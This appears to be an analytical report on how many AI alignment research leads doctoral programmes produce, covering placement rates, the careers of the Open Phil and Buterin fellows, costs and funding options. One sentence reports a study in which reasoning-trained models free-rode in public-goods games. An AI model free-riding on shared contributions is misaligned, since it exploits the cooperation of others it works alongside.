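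Only 16.3% of later job changes crossed from one of these sectors to another, and nearly two-thirds of those were into industry, so academia lost more people than it gained. On average, people had worked for 2.6 years when they moved into industry and 8.2 years when they left it. On that timing, an alignment graduate who joins a company and later returns to a university would have very little of a ten-year window left to train anyone.

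In over a third of moves out of industry, the person took a new job while keeping a post at the company. Fewer than one in ten moves into industry added to an existing job in this way, and nearly half of those involved start-ups, typically with a professor taking a senior role. A count of research leads should include such people only once, rather than as both professor and founder.

LinkedIn is an imperfect source because professors need a profile less than engineers do. Safavi and colleagues also group postdocs with full professors under academia, so their 39%, like the Computing Research Association's 32.2%, is not the share of graduates who are professors.

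### How many ever supervise a student?

Academic family trees record whether graduates went on to train researchers, whereas a tenure-track post only suggests that they might. Xing and colleagues used one such tree to compare large and small groups. In all three fields they studied, the share of graduates who had a trainee of their own within 25 years has fallen since the 1970s.

The recorded shares are too high to apply to ordinary graduates. For physics in 1990, Physics World gives 61% for people from small groups and 33% for those from big ones. In the 2023 NCSES survey, only 23% of people who had earned doctorates in the physical sciences more than ten years earlier held tenured or tenure-track posts. Part of the difference is real, because scientists in government laboratories and foreign universities supervise people too, and the family tree counts postdocs and research assistants as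 trainees. But much of it probably arises because the tree misses people who left research.

There seems to be no comparable figure for computing. Academic family trees are useful for comparing groups within the same database, but they don't reliably show what share of graduates go on to supervise.

### Leading teams in industry

Most computing graduates work in companies, so the total depends most on the share of them who lead research there. That share is also the hardest figure to find. Safavi and colleagues collected job titles but don't report how many people held leading positions.

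The nearest substitute for a count of research leads is an NCSES survey question about the two activities that take up most of a person's working hours. In NCSES's *U.S. residing employed doctoral scientists and engineers*, 354,100 people with doctorates in science, engineering or health work for for-profit companies. Of these, 168,350 (48%) named management, sales or administration as one of their two activities, and 214,900 (61%) named research and development.

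Both groups include people who don't lead research. The first includes accountants, sales staff and product managers, and the second includes everyone who does research for somebody else. A research lead in a company would usually belong to both. The two shares add up to 108%, so between 8% and 48% of people named both activities. Even this wide range isn't a strict limit on the share of leads, because someone who manages a small team may spend more hours writing code than managing.

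The figures cover people at every stage of their careers, and those within ten years of a doctorate are less likely to be managers. They also cover all subjects, and software companies may promote people faster than drug companies do. A reasonable guess for computing is that 15% to 30% of doctoral graduates outside universities lead a research team, an agenda or an organisation within ten years. This guess could be improved fairly easily by looking up the current jobs of a few hundred people who wrote dissertations in 2015.

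### A few universities train most professors

An average for all computing hides large differences between universities. Roy and colleagues cite a study finding that 20% of US universities trained nearly 80% of the tenure-track professors hired between 2011 and 2020. In computing, *Author Growth Outstrips Publication Growth in Computer Science and Publication Quality Correlates with Collaboration* (2019) names Stanford, Berkeley, MIT and Carnegie Mellon as dominant producers of professors. It also cites evidence that departments do not place more of their graduates simply by awarding more doctorates. In *Forecasting Success of Computer Science Professors and Students Based on Their Academic and Personal Backgrounds* (2023), 74% of a sample of computer science professors at high-ranking North American universities had a doctorate from one of the top 25.

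The most prestigious fifth of computing programmes has about half of the grant-funded graduate students, according to the estimate cited by the National Academies. If that fifth also awards half of the doctorates and trains 80% of the professors, and 12% of all doctoral graduates become professors, then about 19% of its graduates do, compared with 5% of graduates from other programmes. This calculation combines a figure for computing with one for all subjects, so the gap is approximate. It suggests that a professor at Berkeley would train many more future professors than one at a little-known university with a group of the same size.

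There are at least three possible reasons for the sixfold difference in placement between universities. Prestigious universities may admit students who would have succeeded anywhere, they may train students better, or hiring committees may favour famous names. The size of the difference looks like strong evidence of favouritism, since students at prestigious universities can hardly be six times as good.

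*Six-fold over-representation of graduates from prestigious universities does not necessitate unmeritocratic selection* (Miuccio, Liu and colleagues, 2017) shows that selection on merit can also produce this over-representation. When a job is very hard to get, committees choose only from the extreme top end of the candidates, where a modest difference between groups' averages becomes a large one. The researchers tested the idea on 1,871 people in 26 American psychology departments, scoring each person by the total of the impact factors of the journals they had published in (an impact factor measures how often other papers cite a journal). The average score was 11.7 at the top ten universities and 5.7 at the others.

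Their model assumes that scores follow an exponential distribution, in which most people have low scores and a few have very high ones. The share of people above a hiring threshold is then:

**share above the threshold = e^(−threshold ÷ average score)**

With a threshold of 10, this gives 42% of students at the top universities and 17% of the others, a ratio of 2.5. With a threshold of 20, it gives 18% and 3%, a ratio of 6. So the ratio grows as the competition gets harder, even though the students stay the same.

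Miuccio and colleagues describe the students' productivity as very similar, which is odd when one average is twice the other. They are more convincing on the narrower point that placement rates alone can't prove that hiring is unfair, and they don't claim to have shown that it is fair. Their model also doesn't explain why the scores differ. Students at a top university may publish in better journals because they were more able when they arrived, or because they had better supervisors and better-known co-authors. Editors may also be influenced by the university's name.

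Whether a department's graduates succeed because of its selection or its training matters to anyone paying for more doctoral places. Suppose 19% of a famous department's graduates become professors. If training is the reason, an extra student should have about the same chance. If selection is the reason, an extra student, whom the department would otherwise have turned down, probably has a lower chance. Many of its existing students would also have become professors if they had studied elsewhere, so the department would deserve less credit for them. Comparing students who were narrowly admitted with those who were narrowly rejected and took a doctorate elsewhere would help separate the two effects, but none of these studies makes that comparison.

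Both explanations are probably partly true, which is a reason to expect extra students at a top university to do somewhat worse than its current students, and to be careful about applying the record of a few famous groups to new groups.

### A range for the lead share

Under a narrow definition, only professors in departments that award doctorates count as research leads. The share of graduates who meet it is between 10%, the Taulbee figure after removing vacancies filled by outsiders, and 20%, the share of recent computing graduates who hold tenured or tenure-track posts of any kind. Perhaps 70% of those posts are in departments with doctoral students, so the best estimate is about 14%.

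The broad definition adds people who lead a research team, an agenda or an organisation outside universities. If about 65% of graduates work outside universities, and 15% to 30% of them lead research within ten years, then:

**low: 10% + (65% × 15%) ≈ 20%**

**high: 20% + (65% × 30%) ≈ 40%**

Most of the uncertainty comes from the 15% to 30% range, which is a guess. If the true figure were 8%, the low end would drop to 15%.

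Both ranges are for computing as a whole, and the share in alignment could be higher or lower. Organisations that are short of research leads may promote people sooner than an ordinary software company would, and several alignment groups are at universities that already train a large share of professors. But some team leaders at companies don't set their own agenda, so they wouldn't count as research leads. The careers of people who already have doctorates in AI safety are a more direct test, though there are far fewer of them.

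The ten-year limit also matters. If a graduate does a two-year postdoc, becomes an assistant professor and takes a first student a year later, that student will graduate about nine years after the supervisor did. Five years after graduating, most future professors will have barely started to train anyone, and many future team leaders will still be working on someone else's project.

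## What became of doctoral students already trained in AI safety?

At least six of the 15 people in the first two classes of the Open Phil AI Fellowship now lead research, and three of those six clearly work on AI safety. Neither number is strong evidence of what the fellowship achieved, because Open Philanthropy chose the fellows from hundreds of applicants, and most fellows were not working on AI safety when chosen.

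The Open Phil classes of 2018 to 2022 and the Buterin PhD classes of 2022 to 2025 contain 50 people. Five of them held both awards and are counted once. The total also includes one person whom FLI has since moved from its 2023 class to its 2026 class. The tallies below, made in December 2026, give current positions for 13 of the 50: all seven fellows from 2018, four of the eight from 2019 and two of the eleven from 2022. The tallies omit the classes of 2020 and 2021, but this is not evidence that their members left research.

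### The class of 2018

The 2018 class is the most informative because it is complete and has had the longest time to find jobs. As before, people count as leading research if they are professors with a group, lead a team or agenda, or founded a research organisation. "AI safety" here also includes work on making models reliable or understandable.

Three of the seven clearly lead research. Aditi Raghunathan finished her doctorate at Stanford in 2021 and is now an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Aditi Raghunathan*. She works on machine learning systems that stay reliable when conditions change. Chris Maddison is an assistant professor at the University of Toronto, which lists him as on leave. He writes on his home page that he wants to build AI for medicine and biology. Noam Brown leads research on reasoning at OpenAI, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI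 research lead Noam Brown thinks certain AI ‘reasoning’ models could’ve arrived* (2025).

Two others probably don't work on AI safety. Janner describes himself as a researcher at OpenAI who works on language models and ChatGPT, and Gauthier is a postdoc studying language and the brain.

The last two are hard to classify. Bosch's *Felix Berkenkamp* lists him as a research scientist, which could mean that he directs a project or works on someone else's. He studies how a learning system can explore without doing anything dangerous, a robotics problem that overlaps with AI safety. Ruth Fong is a lecturer on Princeton's teaching staff. Princeton University's *Ruth Fong* also describes her research on explaining what AI models do, but a teaching post doesn't usually come with a group of doctoral students.

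| Fellow | Employer and post | Latest evidence | Leads research? | On AI safety? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aditi Raghunathan | Carnegie Mellon, assistant professor | undated | yes | yes |
| Chris Maddison | University of Toronto, assistant professor | 2026 | yes | no |
| Noam Brown | OpenAI, leads reasoning research | 2025 (still there in 2026) | yes | no |
| Ruth Fong | Princeton, lecturer | undated | unclear | unclear |
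| Felix Berkenkamp | Bosch, research scientist | 2024 | unclear | unclear |
| Michael Janner | OpenAI, researcher | 2025 | no | no |
| Jon Gauthier | University of California, San Francisco, postdoc | 2025 | no | no |

Three of the seven therefore count as leads (43%), or five (71%) if both unclear cases are included. Seven people are too few for a precise estimate. If the class were a random sample of similar students, a result of three in seven would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 16% to 75%.

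The number of professors is not remarkable either. By the previous section's rough calculation, about 19% of graduates from the most prestigious fifth of American computing programmes become professors. At that rate, a group of seven would include two or more professors about 40% of the time.

### Later classes

Of the four fellows traced from 2019, two are professors. Lydia Liu joined Princeton in 2024. Princeton University's page *Lydia Liu* describes her subject as the theory of machine learning and algorithmic decisions, focusing on their effects on society. This is related to AI safety, but most people in either field would consider the two separate.

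Andrew Ilyas is at Carnegie Mellon. In the Future of Life Institute's *Andrew Ilyas*, he calls his early work on adversarial examples (inputs that make a model fail in ways a person wouldn't) a microcosm of the alignment problem. The institute had asked him why he cares about existential safety, a question that tends to encourage people to connect their work to it. He counts as a safety researcher in the table, based on his own description.

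The other two run companies. Julius Adebayo co-founded Guide Labs, which builds models that people can inspect. Aidan Gomez is chief executive of Cohere, which sells AI systems to businesses and governments. Cohere has a research laboratory, but as chief executive he may not direct any research himself, so his case is unclear. The Canadian Press' *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (2026) reports his view that a small group of companies should not be in charge of making AI safe, but this is a view on regulation rather than safety research.

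Two of the 2022 fellows lead safety research. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, and Zhijing Jin, who also held a Buterin Fellowship, is an assistant professor at Toronto.

Of the 15 Buterin fellows in these classes, Jin is the only one the Future of Life Institute lists in a post after the doctorate. It lists the other 14 under the universities where they studied. Most are presumably still students. Three of the fellows who held both awards planned to start in 2022 and would finish in 2028 if their doctorates took six years. But the list may be slow to record new jobs, so some of the 14 could already have graduated. It is too early to calculate a retention share or a lead share for this programme.

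| Class, as of December 2026 | Fellows | Posts traced | Lead research | Work on AI safety | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Phil 2018 | 7 | 7 | 3 (2 more unclear) | 1 (2 more unclear) | 1 (2 more unclear) |
| Open Phil 2019 | 8 | 4 | 3 (1 more unclear) | 2 | 2 |
| Open Phil 2020 | 10 | 0 | not traced | not traced | not traced |
| Open Phil 2021 | 4 | 0 | not traced | not traced | not traced |
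| Open Phil 2022 | 11 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Buterin only, 2022–25 | 10 | 0 | mostly still studying | mostly still studying | mostly still studying |
| **All** | **50** | **13** | **8 (3 more unclear)** | **5 (2 more unclear)** | **5 (2 more unclear)** |

The results for 2019 and 2022 look better than they should because professors and chief executives are much easier to trace than people in ordinary research jobs. A safer approach is to calculate a range for all 15 people in the first two classes, including the four who are missing. If none of the missing people or unclear cases count as research leads, the lead share is 6 out of 15, or 40%. If all of them count, it is 13 out of 15, or 87%. By the same method, the share who both lead research and work on AI safety is between 20% and 60%.

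Even the lowest of these lead shares is as high as the top of the 20% to 40% range for computing graduates in general, although many of these fellows finished their doctorates far less than ten years ago.

### Four careers

Zhijing Jin's career is what a funder of alignment doctorates would hope for. When she won both awards in 2022, she was a doctoral student in Germany and Switzerland, trying to make language models more robust and align them with human values. She is now a professor with her own laboratory. FLI lists 11 safety papers under the laboratory's name, including some that predate her professorship. Someone else is first author on ten of them, which usually means that a junior researcher did most of the work and a senior one guided it. In one of the papers, models trained to reason tended to free-ride in games where players contribute to a common benefit. Even so, a student who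 joined her in autumn 2026 would not graduate until about 2032.

Noam Brown has similar ability but uses it on something else. As a student at Carnegie Mellon, he worked on AI that plays poker. In *RL for LLMs*, Brown (2026) recalls a 2015 contest in which the university's program lost to four top professionals over 80,000 hands. By the time he won the fellowship in 2018, he had created Libratus, the first AI to beat top players at no-limit poker. He told a panel that people think for a long time before acting in a difficult situation, and that he had noticed this was missing from AI systems. According to TechCrunch, he thinks some kinds of reasoning model could have arrived 20 years earlier if researchers had known the right approach.

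Brown spotted a neglected question and stuck with it, as a research lead does. But his question was how to make AI more capable, so he counts towards the lead share without adding to the supply of alignment research leads, unless his team's methods also turn out to be useful for safety.

Julius Adebayo founded a company. His profile as a fellow in 2019 mentioned robustness, bias and the interpretability of machine learning models, and he finished his doctorate at MIT in 2022. In *Interpretable Intelligence*, Adebayo (2024) argues that attempts to reverse-engineer finished models have produced plausible-looking explanations but no reliable way to steer the models. His company instead designs models to be understandable from the start. According to MIT News, it has released a language model in which every piece of output can be traced to the training data. Adebayo has a full research agenda,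 including an argument for why the usual approach is wrong, but he is pursuing it through a business, so customers will have some say in which questions it studies next.

None of the 13 clearly gave up a career in alignment research. Jon Gauthier came closest to leaving safety work. When he won the fellowship, he wrote that it would support more interpretable and robust language systems and discussion of AI's short- and long-term risks. In September 2023 he joined a laboratory in San Francisco that studies how the brain processes speech. He still analyses AI speech models, but mainly to learn about human language. He may well lead a group one day, probably in neuroscience.

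### What the fellows worked on when they won

The low number of safety researchers does not show that people abandoned the field. When someone online called the fellows early-career AI safety researchers, Catherine, a member of Open Philanthropy's technical AI staff (presumably Catherine Olsson, who investigated the 2020 grant), replied that most of them were not. The other person answered that the case for funding them must then be quite different.

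The profiles that Open Philanthropy published with each class support her claim. Across the first four classes, about five of the 30 people profiled gave general AI safety, or aligning AI with human values and preferences, as a research aim. For example, Smitha Milli in the 2019 class wanted to make systems more "value-aligned", and Dan Hendrycks in the 2020 class was trying to identify the components of safe AI. Two or three more could arguably be counted. So even if everyone in the first four classes had stuck to their subject, only about a sixth of them would be working on safety in this narrow sense. In the 2022 class, eight of the eleven people profiled gave such an aim.

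It is fairer to measure retention only among fellows who were already doing related work. Nine of the 13 traced fellows were already working on AI safety in the wide sense: Raghunathan, Berkenkamp, Fong, Gauthier, Ilyas, Adebayo, Liu, Gleave and Jin. Five of them clearly still are, two are unclear, and Gauthier and Liu now describe their work differently, though Liu's subject has probably changed less than its label. Observed retention is therefore between 56% and 78%, depending on how the two unclear cases are counted.

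None of the other four (Maddison, Brown, Janner and Gomez) moved into safety research. This is a little discouraging for Open Philanthropy, which wanted to interest strong machine learning students in the long-term effects of AI. But four people is a small sample, and an interest in risk might affect how someone runs a company or a team even if their job title doesn't reflect it.

The retention share also depends heavily on what counts as safety. Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective* classes Raghunathan's project under AI safety and security. Her examples include self-driving cars meeting unexpected construction zones and health systems facing changes in their patients. FLI's definition of existential safety research excludes work on preventing car accidents unless it belongs to a wider plan, so it might well exclude this project. If so, the 2018 class could contain no safety researchers,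 even though nobody in it has changed jobs.

It seems reasonable to guess that 50% to 80% of students trained in alignment groups stay in the field. They started out more committed than most of the early fellows, which should raise the share. The people missing from the count probably lower it, since those who left for unrelated jobs are harder to find.

### Graduates of alignment groups

That guess would be better if it were based on graduates of alignment groups, but the fellowship classes include few of them. Only six fellows' profiles list Stuart Russell, Jacob Steinhardt or David Krueger as a supervisor, and none of those six is among the 13 fellows whose posts were traced.

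A group's alumni list is better evidence in principle, because it includes ordinary students as well as prize winners. Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI would be the natural place to start, but its people page is badly out of date, so anyone using it would have to look up each person's current job.

A count of what became of a group's doctoral students should include only people who took their doctorate in the group. Two of the 2022 fellows, Cynthia Chen and Lauro Langosco, had been interns at the Berkeley centre but did their doctorates in Zurich and Cambridge. Counting them as Berkeley graduates would credit the centre with training that other supervisors gave. The count should also start from everyone who graduated in a given year, since a group is more likely to advertise the alumni who became professors.

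A small study could measure this. If somebody looked up 50 graduates from several alignment groups and found that 65% still worked on AI safety, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points. The resulting range would be slightly narrower than the 50% to 80% guess, and it would be based on alignment graduates themselves. It would still not cover students who dropped out or whose supervisor left halfway through.

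### How much credit the fellowships deserve

The high share of leads among Open Phil fellows mostly reflects strengths they had before the award. Over the first four classes, Open Philanthropy made 29 awards from more than 1,130 applications, or about one in 39. It chose people for academic excellence, technical knowledge and careful reasoning, which also help people become professors.

Some already had remarkable records before the awards in May 2018. Brown had built Libratus and won a best paper award at a leading machine learning conference. Maddison had won the same award four years earlier, helped found the AlphaGo project, and was working as a research scientist at DeepMind during his doctorate. They are two of the three clear leads in that class, and it seems very unlikely that either needed the fellowship to become one. Raghunathan, the third, also held a doctoral fellowship from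 Google.

Selection alone can make a fellowship look effective. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 400 students apply for ten awards and the fellowship has no effect on anyone's career. The funder is good at judging people, so six of the ten students it picks would have led research anyway. Of the 390 it rejects, 78 would too. Ten years later, 60% of the fellows and 20% of the rejected applicants lead research. Someone who compared the two groups would wrongly conclude that the fellowship had tripled a student's chances of leading research.

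The fellowships could still have mattered in ways that can't be seen from job titles, for example by letting a future lead switch to a safety topic or spend an extra year on a risky idea. We can't tell from the fellows' careers whether this effect was large or nonexistent.

The same problem applies to Gleave, who might seem to be the programme's best success. He was in the fifth year of his doctorate when he won, and his profile already described work on learning human values, so most of what made him a research lead had happened by then.

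### What a proper evaluation would compare

A proper evaluation would compare fellows with applicants who narrowly missed an award. If the funder ranked its applicants and gave ten awards, the people ranked 11th to 20th were probably almost as good as the top ten, so selection would explain less of any later difference between the two groups. The comparison would be useful even though many of the near-misses would have found other money, because a donor needs to know how much better the fellows did than they would have done with whatever other funding they could get.

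Somebody would then look up both groups at fixed times, say five and ten years after the doctorate, and record whether each person leads research and whether it is on AI safety. The definitions should be written down beforehand, and the people applying them shouldn't know who won a fellowship. Otherwise a sympathetic evaluator could count robustness as safety for the fellows but not for the others.

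Ranking still leaves some difference in ability between the groups. A funder could remove it by drawing lots among the finalists it can't rank against each other, though it might be reluctant to tell a strong candidate that they lost by chance.

The main difficulty is the number of people. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two lead shares at the usual 5% level of significance, each group needs roughly:

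**people per group = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²**

where p₁ and p₂ are the lead shares of the fellows and the near-misses. If the fellowship raised the share from 30% to 40%, this comes to about 350 people in each group. The two programmes together have supported about 50. If it raised the share from 30% to 60%, about 40 in each group would be enough, so the 40 Open Phil fellows and an equal number of near-misses could just about reveal an effect that large. A more modest effect, which seems likelier for students as strong as these, would probably not show up.

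An effect on research topics might be easier to detect than one on careers. Among students who would otherwise have depended on a grant for something else, freedom to choose a subject could plausibly change the share working on AI safety by 30 percentage points. What these students work on also matters more for alignment than whether they become research leaders, since many would have done so anyway.

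In their public accounts of their programmes, neither FLI nor Open Philanthropy compares its fellows with the applicants it turned down. FLI writes that its fellows have made "a deep and lasting impact" and lists some of their papers, which shows that they are productive but not that the funding made them so. Open Philanthropy's pages on its five classes describe the fellows as they were when they received the award. Looking up a few dozen rejected applicants would cost either funder far less than a single fellowship.

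## How many research leads does this yield, and what would raise the number?

Fifty alignment professors would train about 50 future research leads in a decade, though anything from 30 to 90 is plausible. The cheapest ways to raise the number are probably to persuade established professors to take up alignment and to help graduates stay in the field. Both would also work sooner than appointing new professors, who take at least six years to produce a graduate.

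### From professors to leads

Suppose half of the 50 professors have established groups and half are just starting. Within the decade, an established professor has ten yearly intakes of students due to finish and a new one has five, so the average is 7.5. The central case uses a completion rate of 70%, which fits the American evidence better than 80%. It also assumes that graduates who stay in AI safety are as likely to lead research within ten years as computing graduates in general.

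| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students admitted per professor per year | 0.75 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Completion rate | 65% | 70% | 80% |
| Retention share | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Lead share among those retained | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| **Graduates** | **183** | **263** | **450** |
| **Research leads** | **18** | **51** | **144** |

The arithmetic is:

**low: 50 × 7.5 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.50 × 0.20 ≈ 18**

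**central: 50 × 7.5 × 1 × 0.70 × 0.65 × 0.30 ≈ 51**

**high: 50 × 7.5 × 1.5 × 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.40 = 144**

The number of leads would be as low as 18 or as high as 144 only if every input were wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and combining them on a logarithmic scale gives a range of about 30 to 90.

The lead share is probably the largest source of uncertainty. Varying it alone moves the central estimate between 34 and 68, while varying the number of students admitted moves it between 38 and 77. These ranges are about equally wide, but anyone could narrow the second by asking professors how many students they have. The lead share rests on a guess about industry and also depends on how "lead" is defined. Counting only professors in departments that award doctorates (about 14% of graduates) lowers the central estimate to 24. Retention matters less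 (39 to 63), and completion least (48 to 59).

Most of the 51 would not yet be leading research when the decade ends. If the share of graduates who are leads rises steadily from zero at graduation to 30% ten years later, only about 19 would be leads by then. If half of the 51 would have become leads without an alignment professor, the professors add only about 25.

### What the students cost

Because the inputs multiply, a 10% gain in any of them adds about five leads, so the options differ mainly in cost, time and room for improvement. The exception is appointing five more professors, which adds only about 3.4 leads in the first decade because new professors produce fewer graduates than average.

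Students need financial support whichever option a funder chooses. If 70% finish after six years and the others leave after three, the average student stays 5.1 years. At MIT's rate for students on a professor's grant, about $81,000 a year, each student admitted costs about $414,000. Only 13.7% of them become leads in AI safety (0.70 × 0.65 × 0.30), so one lead costs about $3.0 million in student support. At Glasgow's rates, with a four-year doctorate and dropouts leaving after two years, one lead would cost about £670,000 if students there are equally likely to become leads.

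### Hiring professors

A donor can fund a professorship permanently by endowing it, which means giving the university a sum to invest so that the income pays for the post. According to the University of Chicago, a $75 million commitment from two donors and another $75 million from others created 30 endowed professorships, or $5 million each. The two donors offered $2.5 million towards each post, so another donor could name a professorship by giving the remaining $2.5 million. Harvard has sought $10 million per post for professorships meant to widen the range of views on its faculty, as Gerstein (2026) reports in *Garber Tells Faculty Endowed Professorships for Viewpoint Diversity Will Not Solely Target Conservatives*.

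Recruiting well-known AI researchers can cost as much. The University of Chicago's *$50 million gift to advance UChicago research and support faculty in AI* describes a plan to raise nearly $200 million, about $10 million per scholar, to recruit, retain and support 20 scholars who use AI in a wide range of fields.

A $5 million endowment that pays out 4.5% a year provides $225,000 annually. That might cover a professor's salary, but a group of five students would cost another $400,000 or so a year at MIT. On the central assumptions, a new professor produces 0.68 leads in the first decade, so the endowment costs $7.3 million per lead, not counting the students. Over 30 years the same professorship would produce about 3.4 leads, or $1.5 million per lead on the same basis.

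An endowment doesn't necessarily add a professor. At Penn State, a $3 million commitment endowed a finance professorship, which the university gave to an associate professor (Cropp, 2026, *New professorship to fuel research at the intersection of finance and AI*). A commenter on *The role of academia in AI Safety*, an essay urging the field to become a respected academic discipline, suspects that universities offered an endowed chair in AI safety would take the money, let their professors carry on as before and add the words "AI safety" to the press release. The commenter thinks funding a particular project under a named professor is different, because the funder can judge that project on its merits.

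It is cheaper to influence whom a university appoints to a post it already pays for. In 2025 Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* offered start-up funding for new academic laboratories, both to new professors and to people still looking for a faculty job. The call also covered many other kinds of project, and its grants typically ranged from $50,000 to $5 million. If each $1 million package leads a department to appoint an alignment researcher instead of someone in another field, the cost is $1.5 million per lead in the first decade, or $2.9 million if only half the packages change the decision. Part of the package could pay for students.

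Such a package would be most useful at a university that is already expanding. Washington University in St. Louis plans to recruit more than 30 professors over three years for AI research and education, according to its *AI Faculty Cluster Hire*. Alignment researchers could compete for some of these posts, although the university mainly wants people who apply AI in other disciplines.

Canada uses public money to attract and keep AI professors. In May 2026, the government announced C$24 million for 20 new and 22 renewed Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, which are run by the research institute CIFAR, according to BetaKit's *Canada injects millions into AI research program amid “global war” for talent*. The average is about C$570,000 per chair. Each chair lasts five years, as Brooks (2025) explains in *CIFAR welcomes new and renewed Canada CIFAR AI Chairs*, so this is about C$114,000 a year, enough to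 support a student or two but hardly enough to pay for a professor and a group. The programme now supports 143 chairs, according to CIFAR (2026). A safety funder could copy the design for about C$24 million, roughly the cost of a few endowed professorships.

The number of vacancies limits hiring. *Late retirement, early careers, and the aging of U.S. science and engineering professors* (Ghaffarzadegan and Xu, 2018) models openings as the posts people leave plus any growth in the number of posts, and estimates that later retirement reduced hiring by about 20%. If careers last 20 years, the 4,791 professors in the Taulbee departments would leave about 240 vacancies a year. Twenty-five new alignment professors would fill about a tenth of one year's vacancies, or a larger share of that year's hires if departments leave some posts unfilled.

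The organisations these people come from also lose skilled researchers. Someone good enough to run an alignment group could probably lead research at a company or nonprofit straight away. As a professor, that person still does research but takes well over ten years to train one replacement.

### Persuading established professors

An established professor already has a salary, students and usually some grants. If the whole group switched to alignment at the start of the decade, including every student with at least three years left, the professor would produce 5.6 alignment graduates by the end of it, compared with 3.5 for a new professor.

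Good Ventures records a small grant of this kind, $94,600 to Johns Hopkins University so that Anqi Liu, a professor there, could teach fewer courses and prepare for AI safety work. The grant also paid for an AI safety retreat for Liu and her doctoral students. If a funder made five such grants and only one of the professors moved half their group into alignment, that group would produce 2.8 alignment graduates and about 0.55 leads over the decade, at a cost of nearly $900,000 per lead. The professor's existing funders would pay for most of the students, provided their grants allow the new topic.

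If they don't, the safety funder has to pay for the students as well:

- In 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $1,337,600 over four years for Percy Liang, a Stanford professor, and three graduate students to work on AI safety, according to its page *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang*.
- In 2019 it recommended $1,111,000 over three years for Jacob Steinhardt to fund students at Berkeley. Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)* reproduces the grant description.
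- Schmidt Sciences chose 27 projects for a $10 million programme in 2025, an average of $370,000 each. Two of them are under computer science professors at the University of Illinois, as Adams (2025) reports in *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences AI Safety Science Program*.

Liang's grant cost about $111,000 per student per year, including his own research. Even a four-year grant is shorter than a typical American doctorate, so a professor who uses one to take on new students needs other funding for their last two years.

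The number of leads could grow a lot, because computing departments have thousands of professors and few work mainly on alignment. The main danger is that professors describe their existing work as safety research to get a grant, then return to their old subject when it ends. Students who joined a group to study something else may also be less likely to stay in AI safety after graduating. If 40% of them stayed instead of 65%, the cost per lead in the example would rise to about $1.4 million, which is still comparatively cheap.

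### Larger groups

Increasing a group from six students to nine eventually produces 50% more graduates. It produces more leads only if:

**9 × new lead share > 6 × old lead share**

The lead share can therefore fall by a third before the gain disappears. If it starts at 30%, the gain disappears at 20%.

This assumes that the other inputs stay the same. Students who get less supervision may also be more likely to drop out or leave the field. If completion, retention and the lead share each fall by an eighth, their product falls by about a third (0.875³ ≈ 0.67), and the three extra students produce no additional leads. A professor might not notice any of these changes, since each would affect at most about one student in eight.

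The group-size study by Xing and colleagues gives a rough idea of how large the fall could be. In physics, the share of people who went on to train others was 46% lower for big groups than for small ones, according to Physics World's figures. Suppose the big groups trained three times as many people, and that the share falls by the same percentage each time a group grows by 50%. A 50% larger group would then have a share about 20% lower and produce about 20% more leads (1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2). Student support would rise by 50%, so each extra lead would cost about $7.6 million instead of $3.0 million.

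The true fall could be smaller, because some of the difference between big and small groups comes from who joins them. But other evidence suggests some decline is likely. Woo and Shibayama (2026), in *Reproduction of Scientists*, linked 17,010 American doctoral supervisors to 78,102 of their students. Students of supervisors who trained more people over their careers published less and stopped publishing sooner. In Xing and colleagues' data, trainees from small groups in physics and neuroscience went on to train more people on average than those from big groups, although the opposite was true in chemistry.

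Large groups may also make it harder for outsiders to see what each student did. Donna Ginther, an economist at the University of Kansas, and several colleagues studied American doctoral graduates. According to Horizons' *Research teams*, each additional author on a young researcher's paper lowered the probability of getting a tenure-track post by 25%. The group's working paper, *The Rise of Teamwork and Career Prospects in Academic Science* (Andalón, de Fontenay and colleagues), argues that universities still mostly reward individuals, although scientists increasingly work in teams.

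If a larger group added one author to each paper and the 25% applied to research leads generally, expanding from six students to nine would yield 12.5% more leads. With two extra authors per paper, it would yield 16% fewer. Companies may care less about the length of an author list, and a professor can avoid much of the problem by having students write some papers with only one or two others.

Giving students more freedom over their topics might help too. Woo and Shibayama measured how far students' dissertations were from their supervisors' earlier publications. Supervisors whose students worked on more distant topics trained more future supervisors in fast-changing fields, but fewer in slow-changing ones. Alignment is presumably a fast-changing field, so a professor with nine students may do better to let them spread out than to put them all on one agenda. But supervisors may trust their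 most able students to choose their own topics, which would produce the same pattern even if the freedom itself didn't help.

### Fellowships

A student on an outside fellowship at MIT costs about $125,000 a year, or about $640,000 over an average of 5.1 years. The cost per research lead is $4.7 million if every fellowship adds a doctoral place, and $9.3 million if half do. The first extra students would graduate after about six years.

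### Supervisors from outside universities

Researchers at companies, nonprofits and government bodies could share the supervision of doctoral students. The closest existing example is the Alignment Project, a grant programme that Britain's AI Security Institute launched in 2025. The institute offers grant holders up to £1 million and an alignment expert to discuss ideas with throughout their project. Total support for the programme had reached £27 million by the time of its first 60 awards, according to the institute's announcement. The programme supports research projects rather than doctorates, but a professor new to alignment could use such an adviser to help judge whether a student's results would make AI safer.

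The main drawback is the time this takes from the outside researcher. Suppose an hour a week for four years, about 200 hours per student, raises a graduate's chance of becoming a lead from 30% to 36%. After allowing for graduates who leave the field, one extra lead takes about 5,100 hours of outside researchers' time, or nearly three years of full-time work. That is worthwhile if the new lead then works for 20 years. But the organisations that would have to lend these researchers are already short of senior staff, and they would give up the hours years before gaining a lead.

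Advisers can start with students already partway through a doctorate, so the first to benefit could graduate within a year or two.

### Keeping graduates in safety work

Raising the retention share from 65% to 75% would add eight leads to the central estimate and require no additional students. It would also affect people graduating this year. A higher share may be achievable, since MATS's job advertisement *Recruiting Lead* reports that 80% of the people who took its research fellowship before 2025 still work in AI alignment. However, MATS fellows are not directly comparable with doctoral graduates, because they choose a short programme specifically about AI safety and many finished it quite recently.

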